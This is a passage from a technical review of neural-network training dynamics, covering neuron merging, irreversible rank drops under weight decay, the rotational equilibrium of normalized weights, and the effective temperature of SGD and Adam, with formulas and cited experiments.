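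They then counted the independent neurons in each layer, counting two neurons as one if their weights differed by less than about 10 per cent and leaving out neurons with very small weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16 the fraction fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that collapse removes spare capacity. But changing the batch size shifted the counts in complicated ways. If the noise ratio η/B alone controlled the collapse, a smaller batch would have had the same effect as a higher learning rate. The counts therefore support attraction to invariant sets better than they support the formula for its threshold.

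Collapse may also explain a familiar benefit of high learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps. Yet the longer Chen and colleagues waited before lowering the rate to 0.01, the higher the final accuracy was, and the fewer independent neurons remained when they did. A possible mechanism comes from their two-layer linear model, in which weak modes shrink exponentially toward zero while the learning rate is high. After it drops, the strongest of these modes start to grow again, but those that have shrunk furthest take longest to return. The image classifiers followed the predicted pattern over eight repetitions, though a correlation between accuracy and neuron counts does not prove that the merging caused the improvement.

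### One-way drops in rank

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, can make collapse irreversible even in networks with more than two layers. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied deep linear networks trained with this penalty to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. With three or more layers, the loss has local minima that correspond to matrices of different ranks, where the rank is the number of modes in use. Gradient descent can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is too high.

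They proved that, if the penalty and the learning rate are small enough, SGD has a positive probability of moving from a higher rank to a lower one but zero probability of moving back. This is because the penalty pulls weights of size w toward zero with a force proportional to w. If every layer has a weight of that size along some mode, the gradient from the data is at most proportional to w^(M−1), where M is the number of layers. With three or more layers, the penalty is therefore stronger than the gradient once w is small enough, whichever examples SGD draws.

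A jump to a lower rank requires an unlikely run of batches. If SGD draws entries only from the same r columns for long enough, the penalty shrinks the weights behind all other columns, and the rank falls to r or less. Wang and Jacot's lower bound on the probability of such a jump is extremely small, of order 10⁻¹⁵ for a 2 × 2 matrix with a learning rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with three layers at these settings, the jump came much sooner, and SGD reached rank one after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the model at different times and trained the copies with a smaller penalty and learning rate. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry.

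Depth helped on a harder version of the task, where all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps but none of the five three-layer networks did. Wang and Jacot also had difficulty constructing a task on which SGD succeeded and gradient descent failed. Their proof that jumps always happen requires sampling with replacement. If SGD instead uses each entry once per pass, the jump would have to finish within a single pass, which may be impossible.

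Every stationary distribution in this setting lies near matrices of rank one or below, even when the true matrix has a higher rank. SGD therefore gives a useful solution only at intermediate times, after it has dropped the unnecessary modes and before it drops the necessary ones. Langevin dynamics would instead keep visiting every minimum, with a preference for low loss. Wang and Jacot conclude that continuous-time approximations cannot reproduce one-way jumps. This is right for isotropic noise, which pushes parameters out of every flat invariant set, but too strong in general. Chen and colleagues show that solutions of the equation with position-dependent noise C(w) also stay in such sets, including those for merged neurons.

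### How merging proceeds, and conditions for Adam

Ramachandran and Sra studied how runs approach collapse rather than where they end up. Their condition puts an upper limit on the probability that a run escapes once it is close to an invariant set. The limit depends on α, a number between zero and one that measures how strongly the set attracts. If α is ½, a run that starts a tenth of the way from the set to the edge of the trapping region has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever leaving the region. Merging can therefore be reversed until the neurons become exactly identical. In a simulation with six units, changing the task halfway through made merged units separate again.

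They predict that units merge in blocks in networks built from nested, interchangeable parts. To test this, they trained a flat layer of units and a binary tree of the same units, both with weight decay. With 32 units, the tree condensed into a single cluster in 47 per cent of runs, sometimes with two halves of the tree merging at once. In the flat layer, units joined clusters one at a time, and merging stopped at two clusters.

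Most large networks use Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, or AdamW, which adds weight decay as a separate step. In one of the examples with a local maximum, Ziyin and colleagues found that Adam with momentum avoided the maximum, while AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, did not. Ramachandran and Sra prove that trapping carries over to Adam and AdamW under these conditions:

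- Gradients may have heavy tails, but the algorithm clips them at a fixed size.
- Adam's estimate of the squared gradient stays above a positive minimum and hardly changes while the run is near the set.
- The inward pull from the rescaled gradient and any weight decay, together with the noise along the line to the set, outweighs the total outward spread and the errors from momentum and clipping.

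The second condition is the most restrictive near a singular point. If gradients stay small for longer than Adam's averaging window, its estimate of the squared gradients shrinks too, and the steps grow.

Ramachandran and Sra measured the third condition on pairs of units in a transformer that learned modular arithmetic with AdamW. It held at 50 to 62 per cent of the saved checkpoints, and the drift was inward at 63 to 74 per cent. During some periods the separation between paired units shrank by a factor of several thousand, but sudden instabilities repeatedly interrupted this. Their guarantee covers a period shorter than the time between two instabilities. The measurements show that attraction can occur under AdamW in a small transformer, but they do not show that units stay merged throughout training.

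### Moving toward a singular set without moving along it

SGD can be drawn to a singular set and still be unable to move along it, as Corlouer and Macé saw in their quartic valley. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, supply a calculation that explains both. Consider a model f = uwx. Doubling u and halving w leaves the predictions unchanged, so every perfect setting of the product uw lies on a long curved valley. If z is the error in a batch's slope with respect to uw, noise moves u by −ηwz and w by −ηuz. To first order these kicks cancel in u² − w². The second-order terms remain, and they give

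d(u² − w²)/dt = −τC₀(u² − w²),

where C₀ is the variance across examples of the slope with respect to uw. Gradient descent keeps u² − w² constant, and Langevin dynamics lets it wander without limit. SGD shrinks it to zero without any random motion.

The total noise variance for a given C₀ is C₀(u² + w²). Among settings with the same product uw, this variance is smallest where u and w have equal size, so SGD moves along the valley to the point with the least noise. In larger networks, the noise of the two layers becomes equal, rather than the size of their weights. Ziyin and colleagues confirmed this in a two-layer ReLU network trained on noisy labels, where the weights of the two layers were only approximately balanced.

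This movement lasts only as long as C₀ stays positive. Close to the line w₁ = 0, the prediction in the quartic valley depends on (w₁w₂)², which has the same symmetry between w₁ and w₂. Its C₀ is about 4w₁²w₂², which shrinks as SGD approaches the line. Across the valley, w₁ behaves like the weight in f = w²x and decays exponentially. As w₁ decays, the movement along the valley fades too, covering a total distance of about w₁²/w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the starting values. A run starting from (0.1, 1) typically moves about 0.01 along the valley in total.

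SGD can move within other singular sets. Two merged neurons still receive gradient noise as a single neuron and can keep learning; only the difference between them stays at zero. If all the noise vanishes on the set, as it does in the quartic valley, the final position depends mainly on where SGD reached the set.

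## Normalized networks trained with weight decay

Many networks have a null direction at every parameter setting because they contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed such a layer doubles its inputs, but the layer cancels the doubling, so the loss depends on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length. The gradient noise has no component along the weight vector, but weight decay still shortens the vector by multiplying the weights by 1 − ηγ at each step. The length affects the temperature because it determines how far each step rotates the vector.

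### Why the gradient is perpendicular to the weights

Let w be a weight vector of length r that feeds a normalization layer. The loss is scale-invariant, meaning that L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

w·∇L(w) = 0,

so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c,

so weights that are twice as long have gradients half as large. Both results hold for every batch, so the gradient noise is also perpendicular to w and proportional to 1/r. Batch normalization makes the weight vector of each neuron scale-invariant. Layer normalization, which is common in language models, does this only for a whole layer.

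### The equilibrium length and rotation

Let g be the size of a batch gradient when the weights have length one, so that at length r its size is g/r. Because the gradient step is perpendicular to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length after one step:

(1 − ηγ)²r² + η²g²/r².

The gradient step adds η²g²/r² and weight decay removes about 2ηγr². The two balance when

r⁴ = ηg²/(2γ).

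Each step turns the weights through an angle of about ηg/r² radians. At the equilibrium length this is

√(2ηγ).

The gradient size cancels, so weaker gradients shorten the weights but do not slow their rotation. The table shows this for η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005.

| Gradient size g | Equilibrium length r | η/r² | Rotation per step (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
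| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.01 |

If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the weights lose their original direction over about 1/(ηγ) steps, which is 20,000 here.

*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) proved that the length converges to this equilibrium, even before the loss converges, if the average of g² stays constant and its fluctuations are limited. With momentum m, the rotation becomes √(2ηγ/(1 + m)). Wan, Zhang and colleagues tested both formulas by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with η = 0.2 and γ = 0.0001. The predicted rotation is 0.0063 without momentum and 0.0046 with m = 0.9, and the layer they examined closely matched both.

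### Temperature on the sphere

On a sphere of length one, the direction of the weights follows SGD with an effective learning rate of η/r². One factor of 1/r comes from the smaller gradient, and the other from the smaller angle that a given step produces on a longer vector. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction perpendicular to the weights, measured at length one, the temperature is

T = (η/r²) σ²/(2B).

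With d weights there are d − 1 perpendicular directions, so if noise dominates the gradient, g² is about (d − 1)σ²/B. Substituting the equilibrium length gives

T = √(ηγσ²/(2B(d − 1))).

The temperature now scales as √(ηγ/B) instead of η/B, so quadrupling either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles it. For d = 10,001, σ² = 1, B = 100 and the settings in the table, g is 10 and T is 0.000005. With 50,000 training examples, β is 4.

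If the noise variance σ² falls by a factor of 100, T falls by a factor of 10, because shorter weights partly make up for the weaker noise. But they cannot supply noise where there is none. With unequal noise near a minimum, the temperature along axis i is

Tᵢ = √(ηγ/(2B)) · Cᵢᵢ/√(Tr C),

where C is the noise covariance at length one. Weight decay fixes the total rotation, and C determines how SGD divides it among the directions.

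Weight decay also does not act like a prior here. Under a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction, the length and direction of the weights are independent, and the data affect only the direction. Changing the prior's width would change the posterior over lengths but not over directions, so the network's predictions would stay the same. Changing the weight decay in SGD, however, changes the temperature and therefore the predictions.

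Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues derived the same temperature and compared the theory with trained networks in *Can Training Dynamics of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Explained by the Thermodynamics...* (2025). In their analogy, weight decay is the pressure and r²/2 is the volume. They trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of η and γ, with a batch size of 128. The measured lengths matched the formula except at large η and γ, where the weights were longer than predicted. When steps are large, the full gradient adds noticeably to the lengthening caused by the noise.

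They did not test the temperature as directly. They calculated T from the formula, using the measured noise, which varied mainly with the product ηγ. T usually rose with η, but at γ = 0.1 it fell as η increased from 0.1 to about 3. They also tested a relation from gas physics that links the entropy S of the weights to the two settings:

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log γ) = (d − 1)/2.

The measurements agreed to within 2.5 per cent. This is weak evidence for a temperature, because the relation follows from scale invariance alone. Multiplying the initial weights by c and η by c², while dividing γ by c², multiplies every later weight vector by c and leaves its direction unchanged. The entropy rises by (d − 1) log c. This gives the relation for any noise covariance, as long as the long-run distribution does not depend on the initial weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues expect the density in real networks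 to follow a potential like Chaudhari and Soatto's instead of the loss.

In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora proposed that the network's predictions reach equilibrium in about 1/(ηγ) steps, and called ηγ the "intrinsic learning rate". They trained a small digit classifier 500 times on each of three schedules, which began with different values of η or γ but had the same ηγ from epoch 81. After that, the schedules' average errors matched, and the distributions of predictions on individual test images also appeared to converge. In a second experiment, five image classifiers trained on different random schedules for 500 epochs behaved alike once they switched to the same settings.

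The weights themselves had not reached equilibrium. Averaging the weights from any two points in a long run raised test accuracy by about 2 per cent, which does not happen with separately trained networks. Each run therefore seems to have stayed in one region of the loss landscape, whereas the equilibrium distribution exp(−L/T) would spread over all such regions. The predictions could stop depending on the schedule with or without an effective temperature.

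### What happens when gradients fade

Rotation is independent of g only after the length has adjusted. The equation for the length implies that the gap between r⁴ and its equilibrium value shrinks as e^(−4ηγk) over k steps. If g suddenly falls from 1 to 0.01 at the settings in the table, the rotation also falls a hundredfold at first, then recovers over about 46,000 steps as the weights shorten. Li, Lyu and Arora checked this time scale by dividing η by 10 and multiplying γ by 10, which leaves the equilibrium rotation unchanged but disturbs the length. The recovery time was almost inversely proportional to ηγ.

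If g keeps shrinking by a small fraction c per step, the same equation gives a rotation of

√(2ηγ − c).

Rotation stops if c exceeds 2ηγ, because weight decay can't shorten the weights fast enough. At these settings, this happens if g halves in fewer than about 6,900 steps. Near a perfect fit with exact labels, gradients can fade much faster than this, so the network seems to converge.

But weight decay continues to shorten the weights, and the effective learning rate η/r² doubles every 6,900 steps. If h is the largest curvature at length one, gradient descent becomes unstable when η/r² exceeds 2/h. At the equilibrium length, this sets a minimum gradient size:

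g > h√(ηγ/2).

For h = 10, g must stay above 0.05. Minibatch noise may cause problems earlier. When the weights shrink, η/r² replaces the learning rate in Wojtowytsch's threshold for settling at a perfect fit, so a network that starts below this threshold will eventually cross it.

Li, Lyu and Arora illustrate the instability with the loss x²/(x² + y²), which is zero whenever x = 0. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a run near x = 0 first approaches the minimum while y shrinks by 5 per cent per step. If y starts at 1, y² falls below about 0.1 after about 22 steps. From then on, every step overshoots and x starts to grow relative to y. Li, Lyu and Arora saw similar behaviour in a 32-layer network trained with full-batch gradient descent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network repeatedly reached 100 per cent training accuracy and lost it again.

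Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, found that this can become a regular cycle. They trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR images for 1,000 epochs, with a constant learning rate, γ = 0.001 and a batch size of 128. Each cycle has three phases:

- While the loss is high, large gradients lengthen the weights and lower the effective learning rate.
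- Once the network makes almost no training errors, weight decay outweighs the gradients and shortens the weights.
- The effective learning rate becomes too high, and a few large steps carry the network out of the low-loss region. Its gradients surge and lengthen the weights again.

The small network went through such cycles at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3, with shorter cycles at higher rates. No cycles appeared at η = 0.001, where 1/(ηγ) is a million steps but the 1,000 epochs of training took only 391,000. At η = 1, the loss stayed high throughout.

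To test the cause, Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the length of the weights, and the cycles disappeared. In a run with η = 0.01 that normally became unstable at epoch 200, fixing the length at epoch 150 prevented the instability, and fixing it at epoch 180 allowed only one rise in the loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also fixed the length of the weights, setting it to one, in their free-energy experiments, which is why a wide network's temperature could decay toward zero without this instability.

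The cycles also appeared with full-batch gradient descent, so they can occur without gradient noise. Each one took the network to a different minimum, although on CIFAR-100 the weights still had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to earlier ones. Test error fell after each of the early disruptions. Momentum made the cycles more frequent, while data augmentation delayed them by making the training set harder to fit. Lobacheva and colleagues think practitioners rarely see the cycles because most training runs are too short and use decaying learning rates.

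In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) exactly solved a noiseless case in which a normalized linear regression fits exact labels. The only equilibrium has an effective learning rate of about 2, at the stability limit, where the weights jump back and forth across the minimum. With ηγ = 0.00005, each jump is 0.01 radians, the same rotation as in the noisy equilibrium. The noiseless equilibrium is unstable, and small deviations from it grow by a factor of e about every 40,000 steps. Persistent noise can prevent this instability by keeping the weight norm large enough for the effective learning rate to stay below the limit.

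A decaying learning rate can also prevent it. Amin and colleagues prove that the effective learning rate can't rise if η falls by a fraction of at least about 2ηγ per step. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with schedules that kept the ratio of schedule to weight decay constant. Accuracy was highest when the two exactly offset each other, and a 2 per cent deviation, which compounds at every step, lowered it by more than 20 percentage points.

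### Learning rates that fall faster than the weights

A falling learning rate creates a different problem, because it also reduces the equilibrium length of the weights. If η suddenly falls by a factor of k, the rotation and the temperature at first fall by the same factor. As the weights then shorten, both rise until they are only a factor of √k below their original values. This takes about log(k)/(4ηγ) steps, where η is the new learning rate. With momentum m, the number of steps is multiplied by 1 − m.

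Wan and colleagues tracked this process in ResNet-50, with γ = 0.0001, momentum of 0.9, and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The formula gives a delay of about 58,000 steps after the first drop and 580,000 after the second. The network reached its new equilibrium within 15 epochs of the first drop, but training ended before it reached another. Dividing the weights by the fourth root of 10 at each drop removed the delay.

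The delay in reaching equilibrium may help accuracy. Li, Lyu and Arora point out that test error often rises slowly after a drop in the learning rate, as the effective learning rate recovers. Practitioners usually stop training soon after the final drop, while the network is still colder than it would be at equilibrium. A temperature calculated from the final learning rate and weight decay is then wrong, because the length of the weight vector still reflects earlier settings.

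With a smoothly falling learning rate, the equilibrium keeps moving. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, used this to explain a puzzle in language-model training. The equilibrium ratio of gradient size to weight length is

g/r² = √(2γ/η),

which rises as η falls. In his main test, a language model with 120 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, or about 780,000 steps. Its gradients grew rapidly near the end as its weights shortened. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect. The growth does not by itself mean that the gradient noise had become stronger, because shorter weights have larger gradients even if g is constant.

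To limit the growth in the gradients, Defazio lowers γ in proportion to η, which keeps the equilibrium length constant. This largely removed the growth and also lowered the loss. It also changes the temperature schedule, because √(ηγ) at equilibrium is now proportional to η. A tenfold cut in the learning rate therefore reduces the SGD temperature by a factor of 10 instead of √10.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) extends the same rule to other optimizers, such as Muon, and reports that it works across model sizes and training lengths. It also notes that Thinking Machines Lab trained its large model Inkling with Muon and a decay step proportional to η².

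### Rotational equilibrium with AdamW

Most language models train with AdamW, for which the balance is slightly different. Because of Adam's rescaling, a typical step moves each weight by about η however large g is. Without momentum, the squared length of the step is η²d for d weights. Setting this equal to the shrinkage of 2ηγr² gives

r = √(ηd/(2γ)),

and the rotation is again √(2ηγ). Gradient size now cancels from the length as well as the rotation. For η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, a typical weight has size 0.07, and each step turns the weights by 0.014 radians.

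Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived these results by treating training as a random walk in which noise dominates the gradient. With momentum m, the rotation becomes

√(2ηγ(1 − m)/(1 + m)),

or about 0.003 radians in this example for m = 0.9. They compared the predictions with ResNet-50 trained with SGD and a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 trained with AdamW. At a constant learning rate, every scale-invariant layer approached the predicted rotation. GPT-2 needed an extra normalization of its weights to make them scale-invariant, but the rotation was often close to the prediction even without it.

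This balance depends on applying weight decay as a separate step. Adding it to the gradient before Adam's rescaling makes the rotation depend on gradient size again. In a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, some layers rotated about 30 times as fast as others. Training with AdamW kept the layers' speeds similar and raised accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points. Forcing the layers to rotate at equal speeds roughly closed the accuracy gap.

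Kosson and colleagues also replaced weight decay with an optimizer that fixes the length of the weight vectors and controls their rotation directly. On GPT-2, this optimizer and AdamW with weight decay both reached a loss of 3.18, while AdamW without it reached 3.21. This suggests that weight decay helps these networks mainly by controlling rotation rather than by keeping the weights small.

Work on language models generally confirms that weight decay controls the length. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives an equilibrium length and rotation for AdamW and Muon at constant settings. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that with a nearly constant learning rate, weight decay overrides the initial lengths. Gradients can still drift, and in one of that paper's comparisons they more than doubled during training at a weight decay of 0.05 but were steadier at 0.002.

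Amin and colleagues compared SGD and Adam in two GPT-2-style models trained for 10,000 steps. With constant learning rates, the effective learning rate of the attention layers rose in at least 99.9 per cent of measurements under SGD, so the weight norms were still shrinking. Under Adam it rose in 44 to 49 per cent, roughly what one would expect near equilibrium. The equilibrium formulas that match SGD in image classifiers may therefore not match it in language models after this much training.

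AdamW's equilibrium also rests on the assumption that the step is perpendicular to the weights, at least on average, which scale invariance does not guarantee. AdamW divides each coordinate by a different number, so the step may not be perpendicular even if the gradient is. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) explains that Kosson and colleagues rely on randomness or scale invariance to make the part of the step along the weights average to zero, whereas Defazio restricts his theory to layers directly followed by normalization. Transformers do not strictly meet this condition, but in his experiments Defazio treated all linear layers except the last as if they did.

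A small outward tilt in the optimizer's steps can make the weights much longer and slow their rotation. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) calculates the effect when a fraction c of each AdamW step points outward along the weights. If c is far below √(2ηγ), the usual equilibrium holds. If c is far above it, the weights rotate by about ηγ/c radians per step. With η = 0.001, γ = 0.1 and no momentum, c = 0.1 makes the weights about 14 times as long and slows their rotation from 0.014 to 0.001 radians per step.

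## Adam and other adaptive optimizers when gradients vanish

AdamW rotates weights at the same rate however small their gradients are, because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The division also gives weights with weak noise a higher effective temperature than they would have under SGD, though a weight whose gradient is exactly zero still gets no noise.

### Adam's effective temperature

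For each weight, Adam keeps a running average u of the batch gradient ĝ and a running average v of its square:

u ← β₁u + (1 − β₁)ĝ

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ²

w ← w − ηu/(√v + ε).

The constants β₁ and β₂, which are unrelated to the inverse temperature β, set how quickly older terms lose weight in the two averages. The usual values are 0.9 and 0.999, though language models are often trained with a β₂ of about 0.95. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Early in training, Adam also scales up both averages because they start at zero. RMSProp is the same algorithm without u.

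Suppose that the single-example gradients of one weight have standard deviation σ and that this noise is much larger than the average gradient. The batch gradient then has standard deviation σ/√B, and √v settles close to that value. If ε is negligible, Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η√B/σ. Momentum in this form, with the factor 1 − β₁, does not change the temperature. Putting this learning rate into SGD's formula, ησ²/(2B), gives

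T = ησ/(2√B).

If σ falls by a factor of 100, SGD's temperature falls by a factor of 10,000 and Adam's by a factor of 100. Adam's temperature still goes to zero with the noise, but more slowly. It also depends on η/√B instead of η/B.

The continuous-time equation shows where the cooling comes from:

dw = −(√B/σ) L′(w) dt + √η dW.

The strength of the random kicks doesn't depend on σ, so weaker noise lowers the temperature only by strengthening the pull toward the minimum. In a direction of curvature h, the typical gradient is as large as the noise once σ falls to about ηh√B/2, which is 0.005 for η = 0.001, B = 100 and h = 1. Below that value of σ, the gradient itself determines √v and the formula for T no longer applies.

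### Half of the correction

When C equals the Hessian and both are diagonal, σ² = h. Dividing Adam's temperature by h gives a variance of η/(2√(Bh)), which is proportional to h^(−1/2). The table uses the earlier example, with n = 50,000, B = 100 and curvatures of 1 and 0.01.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Variance proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | constant |
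| Adam, η = 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | h^(−1/2) |
| Preconditioning by C⁻¹ | 0.00002 | 0.002 | h^(−1) |
| Ordinary posterior | 0.00002 | 0.002 | h^(−1) |

Adam is 2.5 times too hot along the steep axis and four times too cold along the flat one, so the steep axis is ten times as hot as the flat one. Under SGD it is 100 times as hot. Dividing each step by the noise variance, as the exact preconditioner does, would equalize the temperatures. Adam divides by its square root, the standard deviation, so it removes half of the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. If noise grows as h^1.5, the upper end of what Zhang and colleagues measured for cross-entropy, the temperature ratio is 1,000 under SGD and about 32 under Adam.

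Even this partial correction requires the Hessian's axes to line up with individual weights. If we rotate the axes in the example by 45 degrees, both weights have the same noise variance, 0.505. Adam then divides both steps by the same number, so the steep direction is again 100 times as hot as the flat one.

Rescaling cannot create noise either. If a null direction lies along a single weight, that weight's gradient stays at zero. A null direction can also mix several weights, as in the model f = (2w₁ + w₂)x, which has the null direction (1, −2) and gradients that are all parallel to (2, 1). Adam divides the first coordinate by twice as much as the second, so its steps are parallel to (1, 1). These steps move the weights along the null direction, but always in fixed proportion to their movement across it, so the noise still covers a single line. In general, multiplying the noise by an invertible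 matrix can change which directions are noiseless, but not how many there are.

Samplers that use Adam-style scaling, such as the RMSProp version of SGLD that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend, avoid this problem because they add their own noise. However, their changing step sizes distort the distribution they sample. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (2024) calculates that, in one dimension, several such samplers converge to the posterior multiplied by a power of their scaling factor.

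### What happens as gradients fade

With ε included, Adam's temperature for noise-dominated gradients is

T = ησ²/(2B(σ/√B + ε)).

When the batch noise σ/√B is much larger than ε, this reduces to the earlier formula. When the noise is much smaller than ε, ε dominates the denominator, and Adam becomes SGD with a learning rate of η/ε. The temperature then falls in proportion to σ² again.

At the usual settings, however, η/ε is 100,000. With β₁ = 0.9, gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature h is unstable when the learning rate exceeds 38/h, so SGD-like behaviour would be stable only for curvatures below about 0.0004. Near a perfect fit, the gradients fade but the curvature does not, so Adam becomes unstable well before √v falls to ε. For h = 1 and η = 0.001, this happens when √v drops below 0.000026, which is more than a thousand times the usual ε. The weight then overshoots the minimum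 by more each time until the larger gradients raise v again. An ε above 0.000026 would prevent this.

The two averages also decay at different rates. If a weight's gradient suddenly becomes zero, u halves about every 7 steps and √v about every 1,400. The weight stops moving almost at once, while √v still reflects the old gradients for thousands of steps. If the gradients instead become 100 times smaller, Adam's steps shrink by the same factor at first, and √v takes about 9,200 steps to adjust. During that time, Adam is close to SGD with a fixed learning rate for each weight.

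After a long enough quiet period both averages are close to zero. Suppose a gradient of size g then arrives. It sets u to 0.1g and v to 0.001g², so the step is

η × 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2η.

As long as g is much larger than about 30ε, its size cancels, so a tiny gradient moves the weight as far as a huge one. If no other gradient follows, u keeps the weight moving, and it travels about 32η in total. The first step of training has length η because Adam's correction for starting at zero is still active, but this correction wears off long before a later quiet period ends.

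| β₂ | First step after a quiet period | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45η | 6η |
| 0.999 | 3.2η | 32η |
| 0.9999 | 10η | 100η |

A rare token's embedding, the list of weights that represents it at a language model's input, gets gradients in this way. If a token appears once every 10,000 steps and β₂ is 0.999, each appearance moves its weights by about 32η, because the previous appearance's contribution to v has decayed almost to zero.

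At a singular point, the running average of squared gradients, v, decays slowly, which can first cause a collapse and then reverse it. For f = w²x with noisy labels, the gradient noise is proportional to w near w = 0. While v still reflects earlier, larger gradients, RMSProp acts like SGD with a fixed learning rate, and w shrinks exponentially. As v falls, the effective learning rate rises. Once the random part of a step has a standard deviation of about 1.6 times w, typical runs grow instead of shrinking. With η = 0.001, B = 100 and σ = 1, only an ε above about 0.00013 prevents this growth. The possibility of such growth is one reason Ramachandran and Sra's trapping result for Adam requires the average squared gradient to stay above a positive minimum. In practice, w may become so small that the computer rounds it to zero before the growth begins, and it then stays at zero.

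### The square-root scaling rule

For SGD, multiplying η and B by the same factor leaves the continuous-time equation unchanged. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu et al., 2022) derives the corresponding rule for RMSProp and Adam. It starts with a weight whose full gradient G is constant and much smaller than the noise. Each step moves the weight by −η√B G/σ on average, with variance η², so after k steps the mean displacement is −kη√B G/σ and the variance is kη². Training on the same data with batches κ times as large takes k/κ steps, so the mean and variance stay the same only if η increases by a factor of √κ.

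This rule keeps η/√B fixed, and with it the temperature ησ/(2√B). The full version for Adam also multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ and divides ε by √κ. Malladi and colleagues proved that two runs scaled this way follow the same continuous-time process over a fixed time span, up to an error of order η². As with SGD, the guarantee covers how closely the runs match, not where they end up.

They tested the rule on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. Test accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points. In larger tests on ImageNet and on two language models, small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in accuracy or 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In their Adam experiments on CIFAR-10, β₁ started at 0.999. If it had started at the usual 0.9, the rule would have made it negative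 for any batch more than ten times the original size.

They also tested the continuous-time equation itself. Simulating it directly would take too much computation, so they combined pairs of batch gradients in a way that multiplies the noise by ℓ without changing the average, and shrank the steps to match. As ℓ grows, this method approaches the continuous-time process. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, runs with ℓ up to 8 stayed close to ordinary Adam in accuracy, gradient size and total noise.

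For convenience, the theory uses a variant of Adam that computes the denominator from v as it was before the current gradient. In the paper's networks, this change lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. It would matter much more after a period of vanishing gradients. With v near zero and the usual settings, a gradient of 0.01 would move the weight by 100 in one step, whereas standard Adam would move it by 0.0032.

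### Stochastic models of sign-based and adaptive methods

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derived equations that also cover the early part of training, when gradients are large. They started with SignSGD, which moves every weight by exactly η in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Its behaviour depends on the ratio of the gradient to the noise:

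- If the gradient is much larger than the noise, nearly all signs are correct, and the weights move downhill at constant speed.
- If the noise is much larger, the signs are nearly random. The average movement is then proportional to the gradient divided by the noise, as in Adam.

Between these two cases, they could only put limits on the average speed.

Near a quadratic minimum with constant noise, they found a stationary variance of ησ/(2√B h) for both RMSProp and Adam, which agrees with the temperature derived above. SignSGD's temperature is about 25 per cent higher when the steps are small. AdamW's weight decay γ adds a second pull toward zero, and if the minimum is also at zero, the variance becomes

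η / (2(h√B/σ + γ)).

However strong the noise is, the variance of the weights cannot exceed η/(2γ), where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, this limit gives a standard deviation of 0.07, the same as the typical weight size at AdamW's rotational equilibrium. The variance also reaches the limit in flat directions, because little besides weight decay holds the weights in place there.

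Their equation for Adam differs from Malladi and colleagues' mainly in letting the full gradient contribute to v. In four small networks, including a transformer and a ResNet, it followed the loss more closely than Malladi and colleagues' did, especially early in training. The tests used full gradients with added Gaussian noise of constant strength, so they are good evidence for the equations when noise persists, but they did not cover noise that fades.

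The exp(−L/T) form can fail even when the noise is constant, because v changes as the weights move. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam* (2026) studies a continuous-time model of Adam with noise. If v is held fixed, the model has an ordinary temperature, and a symmetric loss gives a symmetric stationary distribution. The paper proves that, for one class of losses, no stationary distribution with this symmetry exists once v adapts.

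### Which results need noise that stays above zero

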